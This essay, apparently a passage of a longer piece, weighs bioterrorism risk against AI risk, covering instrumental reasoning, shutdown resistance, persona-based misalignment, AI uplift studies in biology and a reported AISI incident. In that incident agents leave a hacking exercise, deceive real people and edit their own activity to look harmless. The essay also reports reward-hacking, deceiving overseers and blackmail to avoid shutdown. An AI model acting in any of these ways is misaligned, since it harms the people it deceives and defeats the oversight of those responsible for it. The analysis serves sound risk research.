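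That objection is fair, but it only shows that Ord could be right. Thorstad has the better case on whether Ord's estimate is supported. Spread over 80 years, one in 30 is about 0.04 per cent a year. If the survey's baseline of 0.3 per cent held throughout, about one in seven epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths would have to end in existential catastrophe. Nothing in the history of disease suggests a share like that. Ord could answer that future pathogens will be worse than past ones, but he would need to argue for that separately, because adding more malicious people to the model doesn't show it.

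Thorstad's criticism mostly does not apply to estimates for less severe catastrophes. A person can think an engineered pandemic has almost no chance of ending civilization and still believe there is a 1 per cent chance each year of one that kills millions.

Mauroni makes a more basic criticism. He challenges anyone to name an existing terrorist group with such ambitions, and asks whether people are still fantasizing about apocalyptic death cults. He also praises a 2005 critique by Milton Leitenberg, who found that studies of bioterrorism tended to rely on spurious statistics and to exaggerate how feasible an attack was and how bad it would be. Mauroni would rather the money went to natural pandemics, which he considers far more probable.

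Mauroni's challenge to name a group infers low risk from the lack of a known example, but a group with this aim might not exist yet, or might not advertise it. His point about the rifle is stronger, but the lower estimates already account for most of it. Righetti's rate for people without scientific training is one attempt per hundred million people per year, which amounts to assuming that practically every violent person will choose something simpler. To show that the risk is negligible, Mauroni would have to argue that even this rate is much too high, and nobody has the data to show that. Leitenberg's complaint about spurious statistics applies to Righetti, whose result depends on an input that different methods put anywhere from 0.00002 to 100 per million. Righetti more or less admits this, and publishes his model so that readers can replace his guesses with their own.

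Mauroni also quotes two specialists, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who criticize AI companies for focusing on the lone attacker with a virus. They think this leaves states, organized groups and less spectacular weapons under-examined. The lone attacker fits the arithmetic because he is one of many independent people, but the cases above match that description less well. The deadliest was the work of an organization with thousands of members, and the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right, came from inside a government laboratory.

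## Whether an AI could turn to mass harm as a person can

Forecasters who estimate how often people will attempt mass murder can at least start from what violent people have done. There is no comparable record of AIs acting against their operators' wishes, so anyone who thinks an AI might turn to mass harm has to explain where the motive would come from. Amodei bases his explanation on human upbringing.

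Amodei writes that upbringing fails to instil good values in some people because of how their brains work, as in psychopaths, or because of trauma, an obsessive grievance, or bad surroundings and incentives. AI developers also try to instil values, but their training process is so complicated that they could get something wrong without noticing. He sees a real risk, though far from a certainty, that the resulting AI would be like one of these people but much more powerful.

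His argument works only if upbringing and training fail in relevantly similar ways. Of the causes he lists, bad incentives have the clearest counterpart in AI. Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for completing tasks, and sometimes it finds a way to get the reward by cheating. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Claude, the company's model, not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. In Amodei's account, Claude had decided that it must be a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome, because it would help them understand the training tasks. So what Claude concluded about itself from cheating seems to have depended on whether it had permission. Something similar happens to a child who comes to think of himself as a troublemaker and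 then behaves like one.

However, nobody has a reason to expect AI models to go wrong at the same rate as people. If they did so only as often as Americans commit homicide, a hundred models would produce fewer than 0.01 killers a year, which would be reassuring, but testers have got models to misbehave far more often than that. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that teaching values does not always work. Econlib (2016), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI, relies on this distinction. It calls "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice. The argument requires that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which the reply also finds plausible.

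### Harm without malice

Human motives come from evolution, early attachments and self-interest, and they vary within limits that other people know fairly well. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) contrasts an AI with a green, scaly alien. Because the alien would have evolved, it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or offspring. If its species were social, it might also be loyal to its group. An AI need not care about any of this. Its goals depend on the data its developers train it on and the behaviour they reward.

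Most people who commit mass murder want their victims dead, but an AI might cause deaths without wanting them, through what philosophers call instrumental reasoning. An instrumental goal is worth pursuing only as a step towards a final goal, which is what an agent ultimately aims at. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out how this reasoning could lead to disaster.

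1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat.
2. Almost any final goal gives an AI reason to keep running, keep its goals unchanged, acquire resources and become more capable. An AI that no longer exists can't finish its work.
3. An AI that can improve its own intelligence might rapidly overtake humans.
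4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing, they try to shut it down or change its goals, and it has a reason to resist.
5. If it is far more intelligent than they are, they probably lose.

An AI with an ordinary aim could be dangerous without hating anyone, if it were capable enough, people were in its way, and it didn't much mind harming them. The rarity of the apocalyptic residual is therefore less reassuring than people take it to be. The AI's closest human counterpart is someone who kills as a means to another end, as Ivins did if the investigators were right about him.

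The argument is weaker than it looks. Amodei thinks people who treat it as proof of doom mistake a vague story about incentives for a demonstration. He says people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often such stories turn out wrong. He also objects to the hidden assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* similarly argues that businesses may well want AIs that are goal-directed enough to see a project through, but that it is unclear whether this is the same quality as a zealous drive to control the universe.

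Philosophers also dispute the second step. On some standard accounts of rational choice, it may not follow if we know nothing about the AI's goals. The case for it is stronger if people keep replacing AIs and frustrating their aims.

An AI may also lack the fears and attachments that hold people back. It has no career or family to lose, and a biological virus can't infect it. Blake Richards and others argue that a superintelligence would still want to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply it with energy and computer chips, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues, who discuss this argument, reply that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help. Even while it depended on people, this need would restrain it less than fear of death restrains a person, because an AI that needs some humans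 to run power stations could still do without millions of others.

### Characters learned from human writing

The alien comparison predates AI trained on vast amounts of human writing. Amodei says models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from this first stage of training. In the second stage, developers shape how the model behaves, which he believes mostly selects among these personas instead of giving the model a new goal. Anthropic therefore trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character of a good AI. Amodei compares this to a child who forms an identity by imitating admirable people in books.

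If Amodei is right, comparing an AI to a person makes more sense than it would for an AI built from scratch. But human writing also contains many villains, and he gives several examples of how learning from it could go wrong. A model that has read many stories about AIs rebelling might come to expect that it will rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game where the aim is to defeat all the other players. Or it might develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a human. Even a desire for power could be part of its character, as it is in people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than they care about the mastermind's goals.

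Some of this has happened in the laboratory, on a small scale. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions. When researchers told Claude it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from other developers often did the same. Critics say that such experiments entrap the model by making bad behaviour the logical response. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognize only afterwards. The cheating experiment is his best evidence for this, because it used Anthropic's real training environments. The blackmail tests show that a model can act this way, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

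A person who plans mass murder has to want it for months. A model that adopts a murderous persona might not keep it long enough to accomplish anything, because models can also display different personalities in different circumstances, as Amodei acknowledges. But he expects some strange behaviours to persist, and notes that models are becoming more coherent so that they can complete longer tasks. A model that can stick to a useful project for weeks could probably stick to a harmful one too. It is still unknown whether training would produce a lasting harmful aim.

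### Ruthless by default

In Amodei's view, training aims to produce a decent AI but may produce a destructive one if it fails. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that a superintelligence will be a ruthless sociopath unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. Such an AI would lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefited from doing so, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died.

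The essay is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, who objects that hardly any of the minds we know, human or artificial, are ruthless. The author concedes that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to expect, but argues that an AI that could build companies or invent new sciences would not be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. The author thinks there are only two practical possibilities.

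The first is consequentialism, which here means that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Planning algorithms work this way, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. People who built such systems before language models became dominant know that they exploit any loophole they find. If you tell one that it is good for a person to be happy, it will try to maximize the probability that the person is happy, perhaps by forcibly drugging them. If you give it a rule against lying, it will only try to avoid getting caught.

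The second possibility is imitation. The author thinks that language models get nearly all their ability from learning to predict what people write, and since most people aren't ruthless, models that imitate them aren't either. But on this view imitators can never go far beyond what people already know, whereas humans invented science and industry with no one to copy, using the same brains they had in the Pleistocene. There would be an enormous market for AI that could do the same, so someone will eventually build it, either by changing language models or by replacing them. In both cases the AI would get its power from consequentialism, which would also make it ruthless.

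In reply to a commenter, the author imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make discoveries, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and errors would accumulate unless they tested those ideas against some objective. Over the centuries, as what they had learned from human writing became a shrinking share of their knowledge, their niceness would fade too.

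Several readers of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* were unconvinced. One noted that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning on language models, which makes it less certain that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. This reader also suggested that a model might learn to invent things as humans do, and acquire human restraint in the process. Another thought that AIs based on language models would more likely than not stay nice, but was less confident about superintelligence. This reader's reasoning was that developers could keep training the model's character while it learned, and the model could judge new lessons by the values it already had, as people often do. Someone else asked how we know there are only two possibilities. The reply was that nobody has found a third in decades of trying, which is a reason to doubt that one exists, but not proof.

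Humans are the biggest problem for the argument. The author cites them as evidence that consequentialism can take a mind far beyond its training data, yet most humans are not ruthless. The author attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave us. If so, great ability doesn't require ruthlessness, but the restraint has to come from somewhere, and nobody has shown how to preserve it in an AI that goes on learning for years without people. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't justify the author's confidence that everyone will die, which also depends on developers failing to solve the problem.

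If the essay is right, Amodei's comparison with upbringing is too optimistic. A consequentialist AI would be more like someone born without the feelings that upbringing works on than like a child whose upbringing went wrong, so more careful parenting might not help.

### The 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally found evidence on this question. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the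 code, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't give a reliable rate for any model. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Even if the runs had been independent, 44 without an incident would be compatible with a rate of up to about 7 per cent.

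AISI concludes that the agents did all this to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a good name for granting a wish by means the wisher would never have approved. The argument from instrumental reasoning would also lead us to expect this, since the agents' goal was harmless and the damage they attempted was a means to it.

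The design of the test was partly responsible. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that agents sometimes overstepped even when they could have completed the task as intended.

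It is much harder to say what the agents thought they were doing. AISI's evidence so far is mixed, and it can't yet tell when the agents understood that the people were real, or how far they believed that everything was part of a fictional test. This matters for motive, because deceiving a character in a game is different from deceiving a person. But models don't necessarily behave better when they think the situation is real. Amodei reports that a test model became more misaligned when Anthropic's researchers altered it internally so that it believed nobody was evaluating it.

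The runs also never made an agent choose between finishing a task and sparing someone's life, so they can't show whether it would kill to reach its goal. To learn more about motive, testers would need to change one condition at a time. They could forbid the agent to involve outsiders, make it clear that the outsiders were real, make sure the task was solvable, and see how the agent's behaviour changed as the harm became more serious. At present the closest human comparison is an employee who cheats and lies to meet a target. It would be unwise to trust such a person with dangerous responsibilities, but most people like him would never kill anyone.

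### Whether the danger lies in people

In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer rejects the comparison because he doesn't think current AI wants anything. A chatbot turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them, and turns the result back into text. He argues that a person who did the same arithmetic by hand for a million years would not understand the conversation, so there is no reason to think the computer does.

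He concludes from this that an AI without real desires is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction. Killing everyone would take a very complicated plan, with a response to each thing that people did to save themselves, and such an AI would have to stumble on that plan through an error. Real computer failures look quite different. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The car failed to brake, but it had no plan to hit her and didn't swerve to follow her.

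A reader replied that Huemer confuses consciousness with agency, the ability to take steps towards an objective. The game-playing program AlphaZero aims to win in the sense that matters, whether or not it feels anything. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2025) challenged a similar view by asking whether human brains do something fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, computation can produce something that at least strongly appears to have desires.

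The AISI runs are strong evidence against Huemer on this point. The most persistent agent researched the people in its way, tried to deceive them, and adapted when they became suspicious, which is nothing like a failure to brake. The case shows that an AI can pursue a complicated course of action that nobody asked for, though not that one could exterminate humanity, since the agent's plan was modest and failed. Whether an AI has desires in Huemer's literal sense makes little difference to the people it targets.

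Huemer also argues that an AI with real desires would probably be benevolent. He reasons that its designers would try to make it so, that humans haven't tried to exterminate ants despite being far more intelligent, and that highly intelligent people are less likely than others to want to hurt anyone. The comparison with ants is less reassuring than he suggests, since people have wiped out many species they had nothing against because they wanted the land for something else. Intelligent people have human instincts and a human upbringing, so their behaviour tells us little about an AI that may have neither.

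Huemer thinks the real threat is people. If a cheap and widely available technology could extinguish the human species, he expects that somebody would deliberately use it. He says we have definite proof that such people exist, and no such proof of killer computers. This is a good argument for taking seriously the risk that a person uses AI to cause mass death, but it doesn't reduce the risk that an AI causes it itself. Huemer argues that we also need to stop people from disabling an AI's safety features, which assumes that those features are worth having.

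Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a broader version that they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here means any human limitation, including ignorance, carelessness and selfishness as well as malice, and it can affect how people design, use or regulate AI. On this argument, AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, so we can reduce the risk by reducing the frailty, which we already have good reasons to do. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

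They agree that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people behaved better, but they don't think the conclusion follows. We could work on both problems, and we might need to study the takeover scenarios to know which frailties matter most. It's also unclear whether frailty is always necessary for disaster. Researchers who work separately, none of them recklessly, could produce results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could call this a failure to coordinate, and therefore frailty too, but then every technological disaster would count as human frailty and the first premise would be trivially true. Finally, they worry that people may not be able to overcome their limitations well enough.

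The charge of triviality seems the most damaging. If a company trains an AI badly and the AI kills people, we can blame the company, and perhaps we should for legal or moral purposes. But we would still need to know what went wrong in the AI to stop it from happening again.

### A human or an AI in power

If people are the real threat, a person who used AI to seize power over the world might be worse than an AI that seized it alone. On average, current models are more patient and honest than most people. Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whereas developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can monitor it more closely than anyone monitors a child. This advantage may not last, because a growing share of training rewards models for finishing tasks without anyone checking whether they were kind in doing so.

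We should compare a person and an AI that have each seized power, rather than the average person and the average AI, because most would never do so. The people most likely to take over the world are unusually callous and self-important, and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI that took over would be one whose training had failed. We know less about what AIs might value than about what people value, so the result of such a failure is harder to predict.

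A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose we score values on a scale where people average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AIs average slightly better, at 0.5, but we are twice as uncertain about them, so their standard deviation is 2. Suppose any person or AI that scores below −2 seizes power if they can.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of seizing power | Average score of those who do |
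|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AI, if bad values cause the seizure | 0.5 | 2 | 10.6% | −3.0 |
| AI, if disobedience causes it and is only loosely tied to bad values | 0.5 | 2 | 10.6% | −0.5 |

In the first two rows, the AI starts out better than the person and ends up worse, only because we were less certain about its values. The last row changes the reason for the seizure. Developers try to teach an AI both to have good values and to obey the law and accept correction. An AI might fail to learn the second lesson and still have learned much of the first. If the correlation between the two is 0.3, the average AI that seizes power scores −0.5, far better than the average human usurper. The AI does worse than the person only if the correlation is above about 0.83.

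Nobody knows the real correlation. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that a superintelligence will care about nothing except its objective, and anyone who believes this should expect the correlation to be high. Someone who agrees with Amodei that models have humanlike characters has some reason to expect a lower one, since a disobedient person may still be kind. A similar adjustment could favor the human. Some people do terrible things mainly to gain or keep power, and might have less reason to once they were secure. One commenter on the essay thinks that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need only slightly more inclination to help than to harm, because he would give up nothing by being generous. Another trusts powerful people so little that he would prefer to accept the risk from the machines.

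The answer also depends on which outcome we fear most. Cruelty for its own sake is more likely from a human, and a sadist who ruled forever could be worse than extinction. But nearly all human rulers want other people around, if only to obey and admire them. An AI with alien goals might not, so extinction seems more likely under such an AI than under a human tyrant.

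## What one person can do and what an AI could do

If one person with a laboratory could cause a catastrophe, an AI would only have to do what that person can do to cause one, without inventing anything. The comparison therefore avoids a common objection. Many people stop taking the danger seriously because the methods they have heard about, such as swarms of microscopic robots, don't exist.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

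1. One person with a laboratory and the right skills could cause a catastrophe.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI could do anything that such a person could do.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, without any exotic technology.

The conclusion follows, but both premises are weak. Nobody has shown that one person can do it, and an AI has no hands.

The comparison fails if no single person can cause a catastrophe, although a very capable AI might still cause one. If an AI can't do everything a person can, it may be unable to act alone, but it can still help someone who can do the physical work. The argument about AI as a helper therefore needs only a weaker second premise, that an AI can supply the skill a person lacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on this version in *Superintelligence Strategy* when they warn that the spread of AI with a virologist's skills would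 make it easier for terrorists and other "rogue actors" to cause a catastrophe.

### Whether one person can do it

The first premise has little historical support. Aum tried to make a biological weapon and failed. The anthrax letters contained a working one but killed only five people. Righetti estimated that even the people he counted as capable of starting an epidemic would fail in four out of five attempts.

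The answer also depends on the size of the catastrophe. Righetti's threshold is 10,000 deaths. At the other extreme, the essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that not even a leading scientist could now make a pathogen that kills everyone, because nobody knows enough biology. One reader disagreed, guessing that a state could have made one decades ago for about $100 million, but that no state wanted to. Neither the essay nor the reader offers much evidence, and anyone who had good evidence would have reason not to publish it.

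The essay's main claim is that AI will make the premise true even if no AI ever turns against people. Suppose that biologists working without AI would need another hundred years to learn enough for someone to build such a pathogen. If AI lets them make that progress in a decade, they will have the knowledge in 2036 instead of 2126. A murderous scientist could then use it without an AI's help. Having AI models refuse to help with weapons wouldn't be enough, because nobody can advance biology as a whole without also teaching people what a weapon requires.

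The author adds that it doesn't matter whether defence is easier than attack, since an ability that was zero becomes more than zero either way. But this doesn't show that the risk becomes large. It could rise from zero to only one in a billion, and how far it rises depends on the vaccines, air filters and monitoring that the same science makes possible. One commenter objected that the argument assumes AI will speed up biology but not the work of keeping biology safe. Another pointed out that the internet has made it easier to find dangerous knowledge, laboratory equipment and like-minded people. He guessed that it had at least quadrupled the risk, and doubted that anyone would take seriously a call from 1995 to shut it down for that reason.

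The essay's argument about time is more convincing. Vaccines need trials and legislatures take years to pass laws, so a century of discoveries in ten years would leave defenders far less time to deal with each one. This is a reason to expect a dangerous period even if defence eventually wins. As one reader proposed, people could shorten this period by steering AI towards defensive work, such as monitoring for biological hazards.

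### What AI knows about laboratory work

Experts have long taken comfort in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn at the bench and can't easily get from a textbook. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures part of this knowledge. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and offers up to ten possible explanations. Several may be right, and the candidate must identify them all to get credit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the test on a new AI model, reports 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

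In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity policy, described the results of the troubleshooting test that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about in its survey. Virologists who saw only questions from their own area of expertise scored 22 per cent, teams of experts scored about 40 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 45 per cent in early 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the experts' score on the text-only questions at 21.1 per cent, so the images do not explain their low scores.

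A virologist who finds three of four correct explanations scores zero on the test, the same as someone who guesses. In her own laboratory, she could try the most likely explanation and ask a colleague if it failed. Moulange therefore goes too far in taking the experts' score to mean that they couldn't do four out of five things in their own field. But the models faced the same strict scoring and did twice as well, so they clearly have a lot of the knowledge that people use to fix failed experiments. Moulange acknowledges that the test can't measure physical skills such as handling a pipette.

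A model's knowledge is useful to a would-be attacker only if he can get it out. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants worked entirely on a screen and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using several AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, typically did a single task under one of these conditions.

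The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. Nearly 90 per cent of the novices reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices' answers did not include everything the models could provide.

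### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

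Participants attempted five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
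|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: what the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: what experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with AI did no better on the main outcome, but with only nine successes in total, the trial had little chance of detecting a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so the trial can't be cited as proof that AI doesn't help novices.

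Other measures suggest that AI did help a little. People with AI succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success slightly less likely, but the analysis gives an 86 per cent chance that it helped.

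The same analysis put the gain on the whole sequence of three tasks at only about 1.3. A gain of 1.4 on each task would multiply to nearly three if the tasks were independent, but they aren't. The few people who managed the hardest task were probably good at the others too, with or without AI.

The internet group is also relevant to whether one person could cause a catastrophe. Five people with almost no training completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and nobody had to combine the steps into a single project. An attacker would have to do all of that himself, in secret.

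### Why screen tests and laboratory trials disagree

The people who write a test question about a failed experiment have already noticed which details matter and described them in the right vocabulary. A novice may not know which details to report, and may not recognize a bad answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered their materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

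Some skills are also hard to convey in words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Between weeks two and eight, the people who had AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

The participants could have made better use of the models. Forty per cent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so asking more questions alone probably wouldn't have helped. The researchers suspect that good results require prompting skills that four hours of training didn't provide.

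The two studies are also closer than their headline figures suggest. The laboratory range ends at 2.62 and the screen range begins at 2.63. The near match is a coincidence, since one study counted finished tasks and the other correct answers, but the laboratory data are consistent with AI having more than doubled a novice's chances.

These findings concern models from mid-2025. GPT-5, the strongest model in the trial, became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes in analysing genetic sequences, the task that gave participants the most trouble. Better models would not necessarily be able to teach manual skills, although AI that can watch a person work and correct them might.

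### Who gains most from AI help

Moulange thinks researchers have studied the wrong people. Many studies test novices because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit, and most have found that AI gives them little help. There is stronger evidence that AI helps people with doctorates. By his account, Anthropic's trials found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly helped them, Claude 4 Opus helped meaningfully, and Claude 4.5 Opus came close to a danger threshold the company had set in advance.

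Wiblin explains this with an S-shaped curve that relates expertise to the chance of success. People at the bottom fail even with good advice, and people at the top succeed without it. As an invented example, suppose that AI multiplies everyone's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by four.

| | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
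| Novice | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| Trained biologist | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| State weapons programme | 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 |

With AI, the novice is four times as likely to succeed but will still almost certainly fail. AI would add as many successes among novices as among biologists only if a hundred novices made an attempt for every biologist who did. That is possible, since there are so many more novices, but the forecasters Righetti drew on thought that specialists were much more likely to try. Who gains most from AI also depends on how difficult the task is. For something no one has ever done, perhaps only a state is close enough to success for AI to make a difference.

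In June 2026 Anthropic assessed its model Mythos 5 against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to produce and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't say with confidence whether Mythos 5 does, and treats it as though it does. The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the handful of world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of this, but called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and "materially increase their chances of success".

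Much of the concern comes from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours over two days to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

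The result is striking, but the exercise was very small, with only six teams. The graders guessed how long the work would have taken without AI, and nobody tested whether the plans worked. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was poor at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors. In the chemistry trials, it presented made-up figures as confidently as those it had found in a source. A novice can't check such figures the way an expert can, which is another reason to expect AI to help experts more.

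These tests mostly used a version of the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model's September successor says that the public version still blocks certain tasks in biology. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the lead author on an August report by the research organization RAND thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, although its capabilities are advancing very fast.

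The evidence that AI helps would-be attackers is therefore weakest for the loner Amodei imagines, who has a killer's motives and no training. The models of mid-2025 would probably have taken him a few steps further but left him well short of his goal. We can't tell from exercises on paper how much further the models of 2026 would take him. The evidence gives more reason to worry about a person or group that already has some of the skill.

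### An AI without hands

An AI acting on its own would need a way to get physical work done. It could hire, persuade or lie to people, operate automated laboratory equipment, or order services over the internet as researchers do every day. A human attacker also depends on other people, since nobody makes all their own instruments and supplies. But unlike an AI, he can do some of the work with his own hands, without involving anyone who might ask what it is for.

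The trial gives some idea of how hard it is to work through other people. Participants in the AI group were willing and had an expert adviser, but only 4 of 77 succeeded. An AI in charge might have done better, because it could have demanded photographs and checked every step instead of waiting for questions. But if untrained people can't do the work, the AI needs a trained biologist, who is more likely to recognize what she is making and report it. The AI would have to deceive her or find someone who shares its aim. With a willing accomplice, the danger again depends partly on a human motive.

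Doubts about how much harm one person can cause also apply to an AI without a body, because it would need people to act for it. If one skilled person could cause a catastrophe, the AI would need only one accomplice. If it takes an organization like Aum, the AI would have to recruit an organization and keep it secret, and each additional member could reveal the plan.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, suggests in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. This would probably work for ordinary errands, but it is less clear that money would buy skilled help with something so obviously dangerous. The agent that tried to deceive a software project in AISI's tests didn't get past a human reviewer, though one failure is weak evidence of what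 a more capable AI could do.

Better robots would weaken this constraint. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, doubt that robotics will catch up with AI, because software can be copied almost instantly while machines have to be built. But an AI would need only enough automation for one kind of work, and laboratories have good reasons to automate that are unrelated to weapons. The claim that an AI could do anything a person can is probably false today, but it will become more plausible as people give AI more equipment to control.

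### From catastrophe to extinction

Even if both premises were true, the argument would establish only that an AI could cause a catastrophe, not that it could cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to extinction into steps. Something harmful has to begin, affect the real world, spread widely and continue despite attempts to stop it, and then people have to fail to survive or recover. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the rest. For example, a convincing demonstration that AI could help start an epidemic wouldn't show that the epidemic would kill everyone.

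Extinction would require far more deaths than Bostrom's threshold for devastation, at which most people would survive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer points out that even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 people out of eight billion, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in two million, including people on remote islands and anyone in hiding.

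Vermeer led a study of this question in 2025 with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They ignored disasters that would leave survivors, and asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They then looked at three routes to extinction for a scenario that would disprove the hypothesis.

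| Route | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few warheads to reach everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Possible, likelihood unknown | Some communities would isolate themselves |
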